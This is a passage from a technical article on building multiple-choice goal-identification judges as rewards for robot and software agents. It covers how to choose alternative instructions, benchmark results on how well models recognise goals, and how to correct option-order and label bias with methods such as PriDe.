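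Their 4-billion-parameter model had an average error of 0.845 points on the full test. The error rose to 1.075 without the videos cut short to show incomplete attempts, and to 1.450 without the rewritten instructions as well. The experiment didn't compare near-miss instructions with unrelated ones, so much of this benefit may come from having examples of any kind of failure in those scenes. The test also contained failures made by the same pipeline. On videos of real successes and failures from a separate project, the added examples made almost no difference (0.806 with them and 0.797 without).

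The larger, 8-billion-parameter model did prove useful as a reward. Training with its scores raised a robot arm's success rate from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. With human rewards, the success rates were 75% and 90%. However, *Position* (2026), which calls for more data on bad robot behaviour, reports that current reward models fail as tasks become more complex. One of the models it tested was trained on artificial failures made from successful demonstrations.

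Guo and colleagues ran a more controlled test of alternative goals, although they used the goals to train the agent directly. A language model proposed other goals for a situation, and the agent learned to rank actions under each goal. With the amount of training held constant, replacing half of the original goals with alternatives raised the success rate in unfamiliar games from 78.8% to 84.5%.

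They also varied the wrong actions that the agent learned to rank below the right ones. Success was 91.8% when these were mistakes the agent favoured, 74.6% when they were random and 67.2% when they were the actions it was least likely to take. The experiment varied actions rather than instructions, but the result suggests that the alternative instructions should match the agent's mistakes. If the robot often takes the wrong mug, the list should include an instruction to take that mug.

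### Paraphrases and overlapping tasks

If the list contains both "put the red mug in the sink" and "place the red mug in the basin", an ideal judge has to split its probability equally between them. Perfect behaviour then earns 0.5 if the reward is the probability, or −log 2 (about −0.69 nats) if the reward is the log probability. The agent can't recover this loss by doing the task better, although it might find some quirk that makes the judge assign one wording a higher probability. The program should remove paraphrases or add up their probabilities.

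Deciding what counts as a paraphrase takes some care. When Lee and colleagues checked their instructions, they accepted "towel", "cloth" and "rag" as names for the same surface if the colour and position matched. They were stricter about the main object and didn't accept "sandwich slice" for a piece of toy cheese.

Two instructions with different meanings can also lead to the same behaviour in some scenes. If the red mug is the only thing on the table, putting it in the sink also carries out "clear the table". *CounterAlign* allows for uncertain cases by leaving some mismatched pairs unlabelled instead of treating them all as wrong. A goal-identification program can drop any alternative that an ordinary way of following the true instruction would also satisfy.

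The program should choose the alternatives before the attempt. Otherwise, it could reward unnecessary actions. Suppose the robot puts both mugs in the sink, and the program then removes "put the blue mug in the sink" because the robot has satisfied it. The judge then lacks the option that would have counted against moving the blue mug.

### When one instruction contains another

Suppose a red mug and a blue mug stand on a table, and the list contains "bring a mug" and "bring the red mug", with equal probability. A robot with the specific instruction always brings the red mug. A robot with the general instruction is equally likely to bring either. If the robot brings the red mug, Bayes' rule gives

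P("bring the red mug" | red mug) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × ½) = 2/3

If it brings the blue mug, the specific instruction has probability zero. A robot whose true instruction is "bring a mug" therefore earns these rewards:

| Mug it brings | Probability reward | Right or wrong | Log reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 0 | −0.41 |
| Blue | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |

Both mugs satisfy the instruction, but every reward is higher for the blue one. The person would keep getting the blue mug even if the red one were closer.

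The calculation is an instance of the size principle, which Tenenbaum and Griffiths discussed in *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference* (2001). If someone picks an example at random from a set of n objects, each object has probability 1/n, so the example is more probable under a smaller set that contains it. Repeated examples strengthen the effect. After three independent choices of the red mug, the specific instruction would have probability 8/9. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) applied Bayesian inference to a similar problem in how children learn words. A child who hears "dog" used for a Dalmatian called Max has to work out whether the word means Max, Dalmatians, dogs or all animals.

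The robot's incentive to choose the blue mug resembles pragmatic inference, in which a listener considers why a speaker chose one expression over another. *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) formalised this in what is now known as the rational speech act model. The listener uses Bayes' rule to estimate which object a speaker means, and assumes that speakers prefer informative words, so the probability of choosing a suitable word is proportional to 1 divided by the number of objects it could describe. Frank and Goodman asked people to bet on which word a speaker would use for an object, or which object a word referred to. The model's predictions correlated with the average bets at 0.98 for speakers and 0.99 for listeners. The listener correlation was still 0.87 when they excluded predictions of 0 and 100.

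In the mug example, the robot's action corresponds to the word and the instruction to the object. Bringing the red mug fits two instructions, and bringing the blue mug fits one. A robot that followed Frank and Goodman's speaker rule would respond to "bring a mug" with the blue mug two-thirds of the time. After seeing the red mug, a judge that expected this would give the specific instruction a probability of 3/4 instead of 2/3.

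Reinforcement learning can push the robot further, until it always brings the blue mug. The information its choice carries about the instruction then rises from 0.22 to 0.69 nats, so even a perfect judge would reward the change. *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning* (2020) describes a speaker with nearly the same objective, which is the log probability that the listener identifies the right target, minus a penalty for the words. A robot penalized for effort would still choose the blue mug unless the penalty for fetching it were at least 1.10 nats higher.

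Lee and colleagues' rules would keep "bring a mug" off a list where the true instruction is "bring the red mug", because it is easier. But they would allow "bring the red mug" on a list where the true instruction is "bring a mug". The simplest solution is never to list both. Another is to make the reward the total probability the judge assigns to candidates that can't be carried out without also carrying out the true instruction. If the true instruction is "bring a mug", both candidates count, so either mug earns 1. If the true instruction is "bring the red mug", only that candidate counts, so the red mug earns 2/3 and the blue mug earns nothing. This rule also handles paraphrases. But the list needs another option, such as "bring a plate", because otherwise a robot told to bring any mug would earn the full reward for doing nothing.

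### Impossible alternatives and "none of these"

If there is no green mug in the kitchen, the judge can reject "put the green mug in the sink" without considering what the robot did. If two of the four instructions on the list are impossible alternatives, a robot that stays at its dock gets a q(g*) of 0.5 and a log reward of 0.69. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only goals that fitted the scene, weren't already satisfied and were achievable. An alternative can still involve an object that is out of sight. If the blue mug is in a closed cupboard, an instruction to fetch it is possible and tests whether the robot searches for the right thing.

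Without a "none of these" option, the judge has to choose an instruction even when the robot is pursuing none of them. If the robot stays at its dock and the judge gives "none of these" 0.80 and each of the four instructions 0.05, the robot's probability reward falls from 0.25 to 0.05. Doing nothing is then rewarded less than a recognisable but incomplete attempt. Early in training, however, the judge might choose "none of these" for nearly every attempt, and a right-or-wrong reward would then provide almost no learning signal.

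A "none of these" option also changes what the reward measures. The true instruction is always on the list, so "none of these" is never correct, and a judge given that information would never choose it. The program could sometimes leave out the true instruction so that "none of these" is correct, but it shouldn't reward the agent for that answer, because the agent could get the reward by doing nothing. Lists without the true instruction are better used to check whether the judge chooses "none of these" when no listed instruction fits.

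### How many options, and when to change them

More options raise the log K ceiling, but choosing them at random is an inefficient way to find instructions similar to the true one. Suppose one instruction in 100 is easy to confuse with the true one. Three random alternatives have about a 3% chance of including such an instruction, and 63 have about a 47% chance. Three well-chosen alternatives test the relevant details more reliably and keep the prompt short.

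A fixed list, as in some training with CLIP, makes rewards comparable over time, but the agent only has to distinguish its behaviour from the same few alternatives. If no alternative mentions the cupboard, the robot may not learn that the mug's destination matters. Drawing new lists covers more distinctions, but identical behaviour can then earn different rewards. Suppose two robots both put the red mug in the sink, and one gets the unrelated alternatives from the first table while the other gets the similar ones. Their probability rewards are 0.98 and 0.70, so in a group of two, GRPO would give them advantages of +1 and −1. Using the same list for all attempts in a group, and drawing a new one for the next group, avoids this.

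The first table also suggests starting with easy lists. A robot that can't yet grasp a mug needs a reward for approaching one, and the judge can provide it when the alternatives are unrelated. Once the judge identifies these attempts reliably, the program can replace the alternatives with ones closer to the correct instruction. Waiting too long would reinforce mistakes such as taking the blue mug.

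Guo and colleagues similarly chose new wrong actions in each round from the current agent's mistakes. Success in unfamiliar games rose from 60.4% to 79.1% after one round and 91.8% after two. The second round also added more situations and goals, so the improvement can't be attributed to harder comparisons alone.

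## How often do language models identify the right goal?

A well-chosen list of alternatives is useful only if the judge can tell them apart. The planning experiment by Gusmão and colleagues tests this most directly. When the log contained every action, the best of the four language models included the true goal in its answer 97% of the time, and the worst 25%.

### Goals from a log of actions

The problems came from four planning domains.

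| Domain | Content | Candidate goals (average) | Actions in a full log (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | Short plans, a minimum test of competence | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| Blocks World | Stacking lettered blocks into towers | 20.3 | 14.5 |
| Driverlog | Drivers and trucks delivering packages | 7.1 | 21.7 |
| Dock-Worker Robots | Long plans with many interdependent objects | 7.3 | 51.9 |

Each log contained 10, 30, 50, 70 or 100% of the actions in a complete plan. The prompt gave the rules of the domain, the starting state, the candidate goals and the log. The model had to divide a score of 1 among the candidates, list those tied for the highest score, and then explain its reasoning. It received no examples and no training for the task. Based on the average number of candidates, picking one at random would succeed roughly 10% of the time. Gusmão and colleagues ran each problem once and did not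 test people.

They compared the models with a simple program that counts landmarks. A landmark of a goal is an action that any agent pursuing the goal must take, whichever plan it follows. The program works out (approximately) the landmarks of each candidate in advance, then computes

score(G) = landmarks of G that appear in the log ÷ all landmarks of G

and returns the candidates with the highest score. For the mug example, the calculation would look like this:

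| Instruction | Landmarks | Score after line 3 | Score after line 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red mug in sink | Go to table, grasp red mug, go to counter, lower red mug into sink | 3/4 | 4/4 |
| Red mug in cupboard | Go to table, grasp red mug, go to counter, put red mug in cupboard | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Wash red mug | Go to table, grasp red mug, go to counter, lower red mug into sink, turn on tap | 3/5 | 4/5 |
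| Blue mug in sink | Go to table, grasp blue mug, go to counter, lower blue mug into sink | 2/4 | 2/4 |

After line 3 the program returns two instructions, and after line 4 it returns only the right one. A candidate's score never falls as the log grows, so the program usually becomes more accurate with more evidence. It doesn't use any information about which goals are common or sensible, so it is a useful comparison for a language model that does.

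### Accuracy and ties

An answer counted as accurate if the true goal had the highest score, even if other goals tied with it. A model could therefore reach 100% accuracy by giving every candidate the same score. To correct for this, Gusmão and colleagues also reported precision, which scores an accurate answer as 1 divided by the number of tied goals and an inaccurate answer as 0. Precision is how often the model would be right if ties were broken at random, so it is closer to what a judge that must name one letter would achieve.

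| | Accuracy, 10% of actions | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% | Precision, 10% of actions | Precision, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 44.8 | 59.4 | 69.0 | 87.4 | 98.8 | 39.4 | 89.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3 | 68.5 | 76.7 | 85.5 | 96.9 | 27.6 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 | 37.1 | 45.5 | 55.0 | 78.5 | 14.9 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 | 31.9 | 36.4 | 37.5 | 44.8 | 16.4 | 32.1 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 21.2 | 24.5 | 3.0 | 23.9 |

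GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model that anyone can download, almost matched the landmark program on full logs and beat it on precision. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model at the time, improved by about as many points from the shortest logs to the full ones, but its accuracy was at least 18 points lower at every log length. GPT-4o was no more accurate with a full log than with a tenth of one.

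The high accuracy on short logs is partly an effect of ties. At 10%, GPT-5.4 returned 4.6 goals on average, and a random selection of that size would include the true goal about a third of the time. At 30% it returned only 2.0, which helps explain why its accuracy fell even though it had more evidence. The effect is clearest for GPT-4o in the Campus domain, where its accuracy was 100% at every level. Gusmão and colleagues attribute this to the model's knowledge of the world, but at 10% it usually returned both available goals, and its precision was 53%, just above the 50% expected from picking one at random.

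Campus problems also make up a larger share of the full logs than of the partial ones. If the mix of domains had stayed the same, GPT-4o's accuracy would have fallen from 44% to about 41% as the logs grew, and its precision would have risen from 16% to about 28%. So GPT-4o made some use of the evidence, but mostly to shorten its list of guesses.

It's unclear why the smaller model won. GPT-OSS produced between 6,800 and 11,200 tokens per problem on average, against about 1,200 for GPT-5.4 and 900 for GPT-4o. The prompt asked for scores before reasons, to stop a model from adjusting its scores to fit its explanation, but GPT-OSS's long outputs suggest that it reasoned before it gave any scores. Length alone doesn't explain the result, since Qwen 3.5-9B, a small open model from Alibaba, produced even more tokens and often returned an empty answer. Gusmão and colleagues leave open whether asking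 for reasons first would help the other models. Developers have released newer models since the experiment, so the table shows how much judges can differ, not the best performance now possible.

### How the models went wrong

Gusmão and colleagues also read the models' explanations for the Blocks World problems. GPT-4o's reasons often contradicted its scores. In one problem, it scored all the candidates equally, claiming that none of them mentioned the block the agent had just put down, when several did. In another, it gave its full score to a goal involving two blocks that weren't in the log. A trainer who reads such explanations to check a judge could easily be misled about what determined the reward.

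GPT-5.4 followed the rules of the domain better but committed to an answer too early. When shown 30% of the actions in one log, it narrowed the list to a few candidates that included the true goal, then chose a different one. It made a similar mistake with a full log in which the agent had built exactly the tower that one of the goals described. GPT-5.4 noticed this but gave a higher score to a larger tower because it assumed the agent would continue building. Used as a reward, that answer would penalise an agent for finishing its task and stopping.

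The prompt may have contributed to such errors, because it didn't state whether actions were missing from the log. GPT-OSS usually handled the gaps by counting how many facts of each goal were true after the last action, which can lead it to mistake a halfway stage for the end. But in one problem it treated the log as impossible and gave all 21 candidates the same score. A reward prompt should state whether the record is complete, since the training program has this information.

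All four models gave less attention to goals in the middle of the list, and GPT-4o tended to favour the first. These observations come from reading the explanations. Measuring the effect would require showing the models the same goals in different orders.

### Goals from screen recordings

Planning logs are unusually clean evidence because they list each action by name, but a judge for an agent that operates software may have only a screen recording. In *GUIDE*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded 54 novices using programs such as Photoshop and Excel while describing aloud what they were doing. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the narration to write the person's immediate goal in each short clip, along with three plausible wrong answers. Yang and colleagues then checked the questions and kept 89% of them, about 1,300. For one clip of someone editing a chart, the options included changing an axis's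 start date, changing its end date and changing its date interval.

The tested models received 32 frames from a clip, without the narration. Random guessing would score 25%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest at 71.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was second at 67.8%. Three open models with about 8 billion parameters each scored between 43.8% and 62.7%. The results include no human score, so it's hard to know how many errors occurred because the clip didn't reveal the goal. The prompt also named the software and the person's overall task, which could help a model rule out some options without understanding the recording.

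In a stricter test, each model compared the true goal with each of the three wrong answers separately and had to choose correctly every time. Random guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. Claude's score fell to 65.4%, and the weakest model, InternVideo2.5-8B, dropped from 43.8% to 28.0%.

Accuracy rose as the models saw more of each clip, so they were using the recording to some extent. But they were poor at noticing when a person was struggling. When classifying the person's behaviour, they recognised 7% of cases of frustration and 4% of cases of debugging, and usually labelled both as confident action or exploration. If a judge interprets an agent's behaviour in the same way, it may treat aimless clicking near the right button as a purposeful attempt.

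### Goals from video

In *EgoToM* (Li, Veerabadran and colleagues, 2025), models watched video from a camera worn by someone doing everyday tasks and chose that person's goal from three options. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the true goal using descriptions of the whole video, including what happened after the question. It wrote the wrong goals from the earlier part alone. Random guessing would score 33%. Most models scored above 80% when they had enough context. People scored close to 90%, but only four took part.

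When Li and colleagues built the test, they gave two language models the questions without any video or description, and discarded those that either model answered correctly in all three orderings of the options. They applied this filter to questions about 6,400 clips, and only 1,700 goal questions remained. This suggests that most of the original questions could be answered from their wording alone. If a trainer generates alternatives in the same way and skips the filter, a judge could score well on a test set without using any information about what the agent did.

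Questions about the person's next actions were much harder. The best models scored about 50% and people scored 77%, while guessing among the four options would score 25%. One reason is that the wrong answers to these questions all had to fit the person's true goal, so knowing the general activity wasn't enough to rule them out. A judge that can tell cooking from gardening may therefore still fail to tell apart different instructions involving the same mug.

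In *Video-Only ToM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more models on the same benchmark. On goal questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 86.9% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 86.0%, compared with 88 to 89% for people. GPT-4o scored only 68.7%. However, the scores depended heavily on the list of options. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had to state the goal in its own words, only 20.2% of its answers were both correct and informative. Most of its answers were true but too vague to be useful.

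Liu and colleagues also added random noise to the video frames. The goal accuracy of a smaller model, LLaVA-Next-Video-7B, fell from 61.5% to 47.0%, so the model had evidently been using the video. Its accuracy with noise was still 14 points above chance, which could come from the parts of the frames that were still visible or from guesses based on the wording. On next-action questions, its accuracy was at chance both without noise (24.0%) and with it (25.1%), so the video did not help.

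Accuracy also depends on how the log describes what happened. *How well can LLMs provide planning feedback in grounded environments?* (Li and Zhong, 2025) studied a related task in which the model knows the goal and picks the better of two actions. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 was right 98% of the time in a grid world where the agent fetches a key and unlocks a door. It was right only 56% of the time, where chance is 50%, when the actions were robot arm movements written as numbers. Models that received an image instead of the text did better with the arm. A log for a language-model judge should therefore contain events such as "grasps the red mug" rather than coordinates.

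### A judge that guesses from expectations

A judge can draw on both what the agent did and what people usually ask for in such a scene. Knowing what people usually ask for raises accuracy on a test set in which common goals are often the true ones, but it doesn't help training. If the judge's answer doesn't depend on the trajectory, every attempt at an instruction has the same expected reward, so each attempt's expected advantage is zero.

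Suppose two judges see records of robots that followed each of the four mug instructions. The table uses illustrative numbers to show how often each judge picks "put the red mug in the sink".

| Instruction the robot followed | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Put the red mug in the sink | 80% | 60% |
| Wash the red mug | 80% | 25% |
| Put the red mug in the cupboard | 80% | 10% |
| Put the blue mug in the sink | 80% | 5% |

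On a test in which the true instruction is nearly always "put the red mug in the sink", Judge 1 scores about 80% and Judge 2 about 60%. But only Judge 2 can teach the robot anything. Let p be the probability that the judge picks the true instruction when the robot follows it, and r the probability that it does so when the robot does something else. The useful quantity is p − r, which is 0 for Judge 1 and about 0.47 for Judge 2 (averaging over the three wrong behaviours). With a right-or-wrong reward, the number of attempts of each kind needed for the difference to reach two standard errors is

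n = 4 × [p(1 − p) + r(1 − r)] / (p − r)²

This gives seven attempts for Judge 2. For Judge 1, no number is enough.

When a study reports only accuracy, the slope of accuracy against evidence is a rough substitute for p − r. By that standard, GPT-4o's 44% in the planning experiment is worth much less than the landmark program's 45% at the same level of evidence, because only the program improved as the log grew. Accuracy with all the evidence also matters, since the judge will normally read complete records. Qwen 3.5-9B, for example, improved by 21 points but was still wrong three times out of four.

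The partial logs also differ from a robot's unfinished attempts. Gusmão and colleagues deleted actions at random from successful plans, so a log with half its actions could still contain the decisive last step, which a robot that stops halfway never reaches. Accuracy on these logs may therefore overstate how well a judge would identify goals from the incomplete attempts common early in training.

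### A check before training

A trainer can measure p and r directly with a small set of trajectories whose instructions are known. Some such trajectories already exist for software agents. In *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories*, Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues (2024) built their test of open-ended goal identification from Android and web datasets that other researchers had collected to train these agents. For a robot, the trainer can use demonstrations or scripted attempts.

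1. Collect the same number of trajectories for each of the K instructions in one scene, for example 25 for each of four. Include clumsy attempts and attempts that stop early, since the agent will produce both.
2. Show the judge each trajectory with all K instructions, in random order, and record how often it picks each one. In a set balanced like this, a judge that ignores the trajectory scores exactly 1/K on average, whatever its expectations.
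3. Swap the instructions. Treat the instruction from one trajectory as the true one for another in the same scene, and calculate the reward. It should fall sharply. Do this for every pair of instructions, because a good average can hide one pair that the judge can't separate, such as putting a mug in the sink and washing it.
4. Cut each record after 25, 50 and 75% of its actions and repeat the test. The judge should become more accurate as the record grows, and should spread its probability over several instructions while they all still fit.
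5. Replace the names. Call the red mug "object 7" and the sink "place 3" in both the record and the instructions, and run the test again.

With 100 trajectories, the standard error of a 70% score is about 4.6 points. That is precise enough to distinguish a working judge from one that guesses, but not to choose between two good judges.

Renaming removes most clues about which instruction is likely but keeps the sequence of events intact. Gusmão and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models' planning ability collapsed after such a change, but they did not test it on goal recognition. A lower score after renaming can be hard to interpret, because some knowledge of the world is legitimate evidence. For example, the judge has to know that washing requires water to conclude that the robot wasn't washing the mug, and it can't apply that knowledge to "object 7" and "place 3". The trainer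 can make up for this by adding the relevant rules to the prompt, as in the planning experiment. If the judge still can't tell "object 7" from "object 8" when the record states which one the robot grasped, it was relying on the names.

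## How much do option order and option labels change the answer?

A judge can weigh the evidence sensibly and still pick the wrong letter because of how the options are laid out. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Park and Lee (2026) give an example from a school science test. They asked Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, which type of energy a radiator gives off. With "heat" at A, the model answered A. When they moved "heat" to B, C and D, the model still answered A, although A now held "electrical", "solar" or "light". "Heat" received 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability in those three orders, and the option at A received the rest.

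A model that changes its answer when the options are reordered could have position bias, a preference for an option because of its place in the list, or label bias, a preference for its letter. In an ordinary list A always comes first, so moving the answers around measures both biases together. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues, 2025) used this design with questions from Chilean teachers' exams. Some models avoided D, but the experiment couldn't show whether they avoided the letter or the last place.

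### Telling the two biases apart

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models on the benchmarks ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects. They first moved every correct answer to the same letter. The table shows three models' accuracy on MMLU, in per cent.

| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
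|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon-Instruct-40B | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

LLaMA favoured A and Falcon favoured D, so no single letter is safe to avoid or prefer with every judge.

To separate the biases, Zheng and colleagues changed the labels in several ways. They calculated accuracy separately for questions with the correct answer at A, B, C and D, and used the standard deviation of the four results as a measure of bias. These are the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU:

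| Prompt | Bias (points) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D in order | 5.5 | 67.2 |
| a, b, c, d | 6.8 | 67.0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3.8 | 65.8 |
| Letters in shuffled order, such as B, D, A, C | 5.1 | 63.9 |
| No labels | 1.0 | 66.7 |
| A warning that the options are in random order | 6.1 | 66.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.5 | 66.8 |

Shuffling the letters separates a preference for a letter from a preference for a position, because B can then appear anywhere in the list. When Zheng and colleagues did this, the bias hardly changed, which suggests that it came from the letters. When they removed the labels, so that only a position preference could remain, the bias almost disappeared. They concluded that label bias was the main cause and that position bias was weaker and less regular.

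The second test also changes how the model answers, which may explain some of the improvement. Without letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to write out its chosen option, and Zheng and colleagues scored the open models by the likelihood of each option's text. Removing the labels reduced LLaMA-30B's bias only from 8.5 to 7.0 points, and Llama-2-70B's bias rose from 4.1 to 4.9.

Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave models lists of 5 to 640 numbered candidates. The models favoured early candidates more as the list grew, even when the numbers ran from highest to lowest. With 160 candidates in a medical diagnosis task, three open models chose from the first fifth of the list in 46% to 81% of cases, although the correct answers were spread evenly. GPT-5.4's accuracy on the same task fell from 98.5% with 5 candidates to 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640. A trainer who lengthens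 the list to raise the log K ceiling may therefore get a less reliable judge.

The position a model favours can also change with the number of options. *SCOPE* (2025) reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the last of four options but leaned towards the middle when given five. Position bias measured with one list length may therefore not apply to another.

### The first token and the written answer

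A graded reward usually uses the letters' probabilities at the first token of the judge's answer. But a chat model may begin with "Sure!" or "Answer:" instead of a letter. Suppose A gets a probability of 0.002 at that token and B, C and D get 0.001 each. After rescaling, q(g) is 0.40 for A and 0.20 for each of the others, although 99.5% of the probability was on tokens other than these four letters.

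In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) told four open models to reply to MMLU questions with a single letter. They compared the most probable letter at the first token with the answer the model wrote. They also swapped the options repeatedly and measured how much each answer varied, as entropy in bits (0 means the answer never changed).

| Model | First token and written answer disagree | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written | Entropy, first token | Entropy, written |
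|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

Using the second token for Llama and the third for Gemma helped slightly, but the written answers were still more consistent. For the two models whose own answers conflicted more than half the time, written answers were also less biased than first-token answers corrected with PriDe, the method Zheng and colleagues developed for this problem.

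These are old, small models, and Mistral's results show that the gap nearly disappears when a model follows the answer format. Before training, a program can check whether the K letters together receive almost all the probability at the token it reads. If they don't, the program can supply the start of the answer so that the model only has to add the letter, or it can switch to the share-of-samples reward, which uses written answers.

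### Newer models and reasoning

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test on recent models, moving all correct answers to one letter. The table gives the difference in MMLU accuracy, in points, between the best and worst letter. All the models had their built-in reasoning mode switched off.

| Model | Direct answer | Told to think step by step |
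|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Thinking step by step reduced the difference for most models, but model size alone did not reliably predict it. Adding five solved examples raised Qwen3-1.7B's difference to 56.9 points, possibly because some letters appeared more often among the examples' answers. Language also mattered, and GPT-5.2's difference was 20.8 points in Chinese even with step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.2 became less biased with its reasoning mode on, and Li and colleagues describe such models as nearly immune to position bias.

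Other results suggest that this conclusion may not hold in general. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) tested reasoning models on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, and found that changing the order of the options or the position of the correct answer moved scores by more than 5 points in most cases. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning made position bias worse in three of four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B's estimated bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63, while Qwen 3 8B's changed direction, from 0.31 to −1.14.

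The difficulty of the questions may explain part of the disagreement. Ok and colleagues tested 41 versions of open models on 12 benchmarks and found that answers changed with the order mainly when the two leading options had similar probabilities. When a question whose answer changed was compared with one whose answer didn't, the first had the smaller gap between those probabilities about 85% of the time. Most MMLU questions are easy for strong models, so their two leading options are seldom close. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports that position bias is greatest when candidates are similar in quality. Order is therefore likely to matter most for the near-miss instructions that teach an agent the most.

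Language models that judge other models' work show the same weakness. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini compared two responses to each of 29 questions and preferred the first in 72% of cases. GPT-4.1-mini did so in 59%, which could be chance. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studied judges that score responses against a written rubric. Switching from a fixed order to a balanced one changed the top-ranked response on 15% to 41% of prompts. The change was at least 21% even for the judge with the lowest overall bias, because biases that cancel on average can still alter individual rankings. These judges assessed quality rather than goals, and the only evidence from goal recognition is Gusmão and colleagues' observation that models neglected the middle of the list.

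### A worked example

Suppose the robot carries the red mug towards the sink but runs out of time before lowering it. On the evidence alone, the judge would give content probabilities, c(g), of 0.40 to "put the red mug in the sink" (the true instruction), 0.30 to washing it, 0.20 to the cupboard and 0.10 to the blue mug. The judge also has a label prior that favours early letters regardless of what they stand for, with 0.40 for A, 0.30 for B, 0.20 for C and 0.10 for D.

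PriDe assumes that the judge's reported probability for a letter is proportional to the product of the two:

P(letter) ∝ prior(letter) × c(instruction at that letter)

With the true instruction at A and the others in the order given, the products are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01. They sum to 0.30, so the judge assigns the true instruction a probability of 0.16 / 0.30 = 0.53. If the true instruction moves to D and the others shift up, the products from A to D are 0.12, 0.06, 0.02 and 0.04, which sum to 0.24. The judge then assigns 0.04 / 0.24 = 0.17 to the true instruction and 0.50 to washing the mug. Its choice changes from right to wrong, although the robot, the record and the four instructions are the same.

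### How PriDe removes the prior

PriDe estimates the label prior from a small sample and then divides it out. It doesn't need to know the true instructions. For a judge of goals, the steps would be:

1. Take a sample of the trajectories, for example 5%. Show the judge each one K times and rotate the instructions, so that every instruction appears once at every letter.
2. For each letter, average the logarithm of its reported probability over the K orders.
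3. Exponentiate the averages and divide by their sum. The result is the label prior for that trajectory.
4. Average these priors over the sample.
5. Show the judge every other trajectory once. Divide each letter's probability by its prior, and rescale the results so that they sum to 1.

Step 2 works because each instruction has appeared under every letter exactly once. The instructions therefore add the same amount to every letter's average, and any differences between the averages come only from the prior. In the mug example, the averages are 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, which is exactly the prior. Dividing by the prior turns both 0.53 and 0.17 back into 0.40.

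The alternative is to ask about every trajectory in several orders and combine the answers. Zheng and colleagues compared PriDe with averaging over the K rotations and over all K! possible orders. Ok and colleagues tested a version that needs fewer queries: ask in one order and its reverse, then multiply each instruction's two probabilities. The next table shows the results of these methods on the mug example. For the reversed pair, the probabilities are the square roots of the products, rescaled to sum to 1. The range shows how q(g*) varies with the list's starting rotation.

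| Method | q(g*) for the true instruction | Judge calls for 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One order | 0.17 to 0.53 | 8 |
| One order and its reverse | 0.36 to 0.44 | 16 |
| Average of 4 rotations | 0.39 | 32 |
| Average of all 24 orders | 0.39 | 192 |
| PriDe, with a 5% sample | 0.40 | about 9 on average |

With ten options, using every rotation would take 10 calls per attempt, and using every possible order would take about 3.6 million. Choosing one order at random requires no extra calls, but it leaves each individual q(g*) as biased as before.

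PriDe reduces bias and raises accuracy less than full rotation does. On ARC-Challenge, across Zheng and colleagues' 20 models, PriDe reduced bias by an average of 5.6 points and raised accuracy by 1.3 points, while averaging over rotations reduced bias by 8.6 points and raised accuracy by 5.7. One reason is that rotation averages several predictions for the same question, so it can also reduce errors unrelated to the option letters.

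A program that already randomises the order can estimate the prior without extra calls. Each instruction appears under each letter equally often, so the judge's average probability for a letter shows how much the judge favours that letter. In the mug example, these averages are 0.39, 0.30, 0.21 and 0.10. Ok and colleagues found that a similar correction worked about as well as PriDe. The program should re-estimate the prior as the agent's behaviour changes during training, because Zheng and colleagues found that a prior from one subject transferred reasonably well to others but could lower accuracy slightly when the subjects were very different.

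Ok and colleagues' results also show how far PriDe's assumption holds. They measured how much accuracy depended on the correct answer's letter, and how many questions a model gave the same wrong answer to in every rotation. The table covers questions with at least three options.

| Method | Gap between best and worst letter (points) | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in consistently wrong answers (points) |
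|---|---|---|---|
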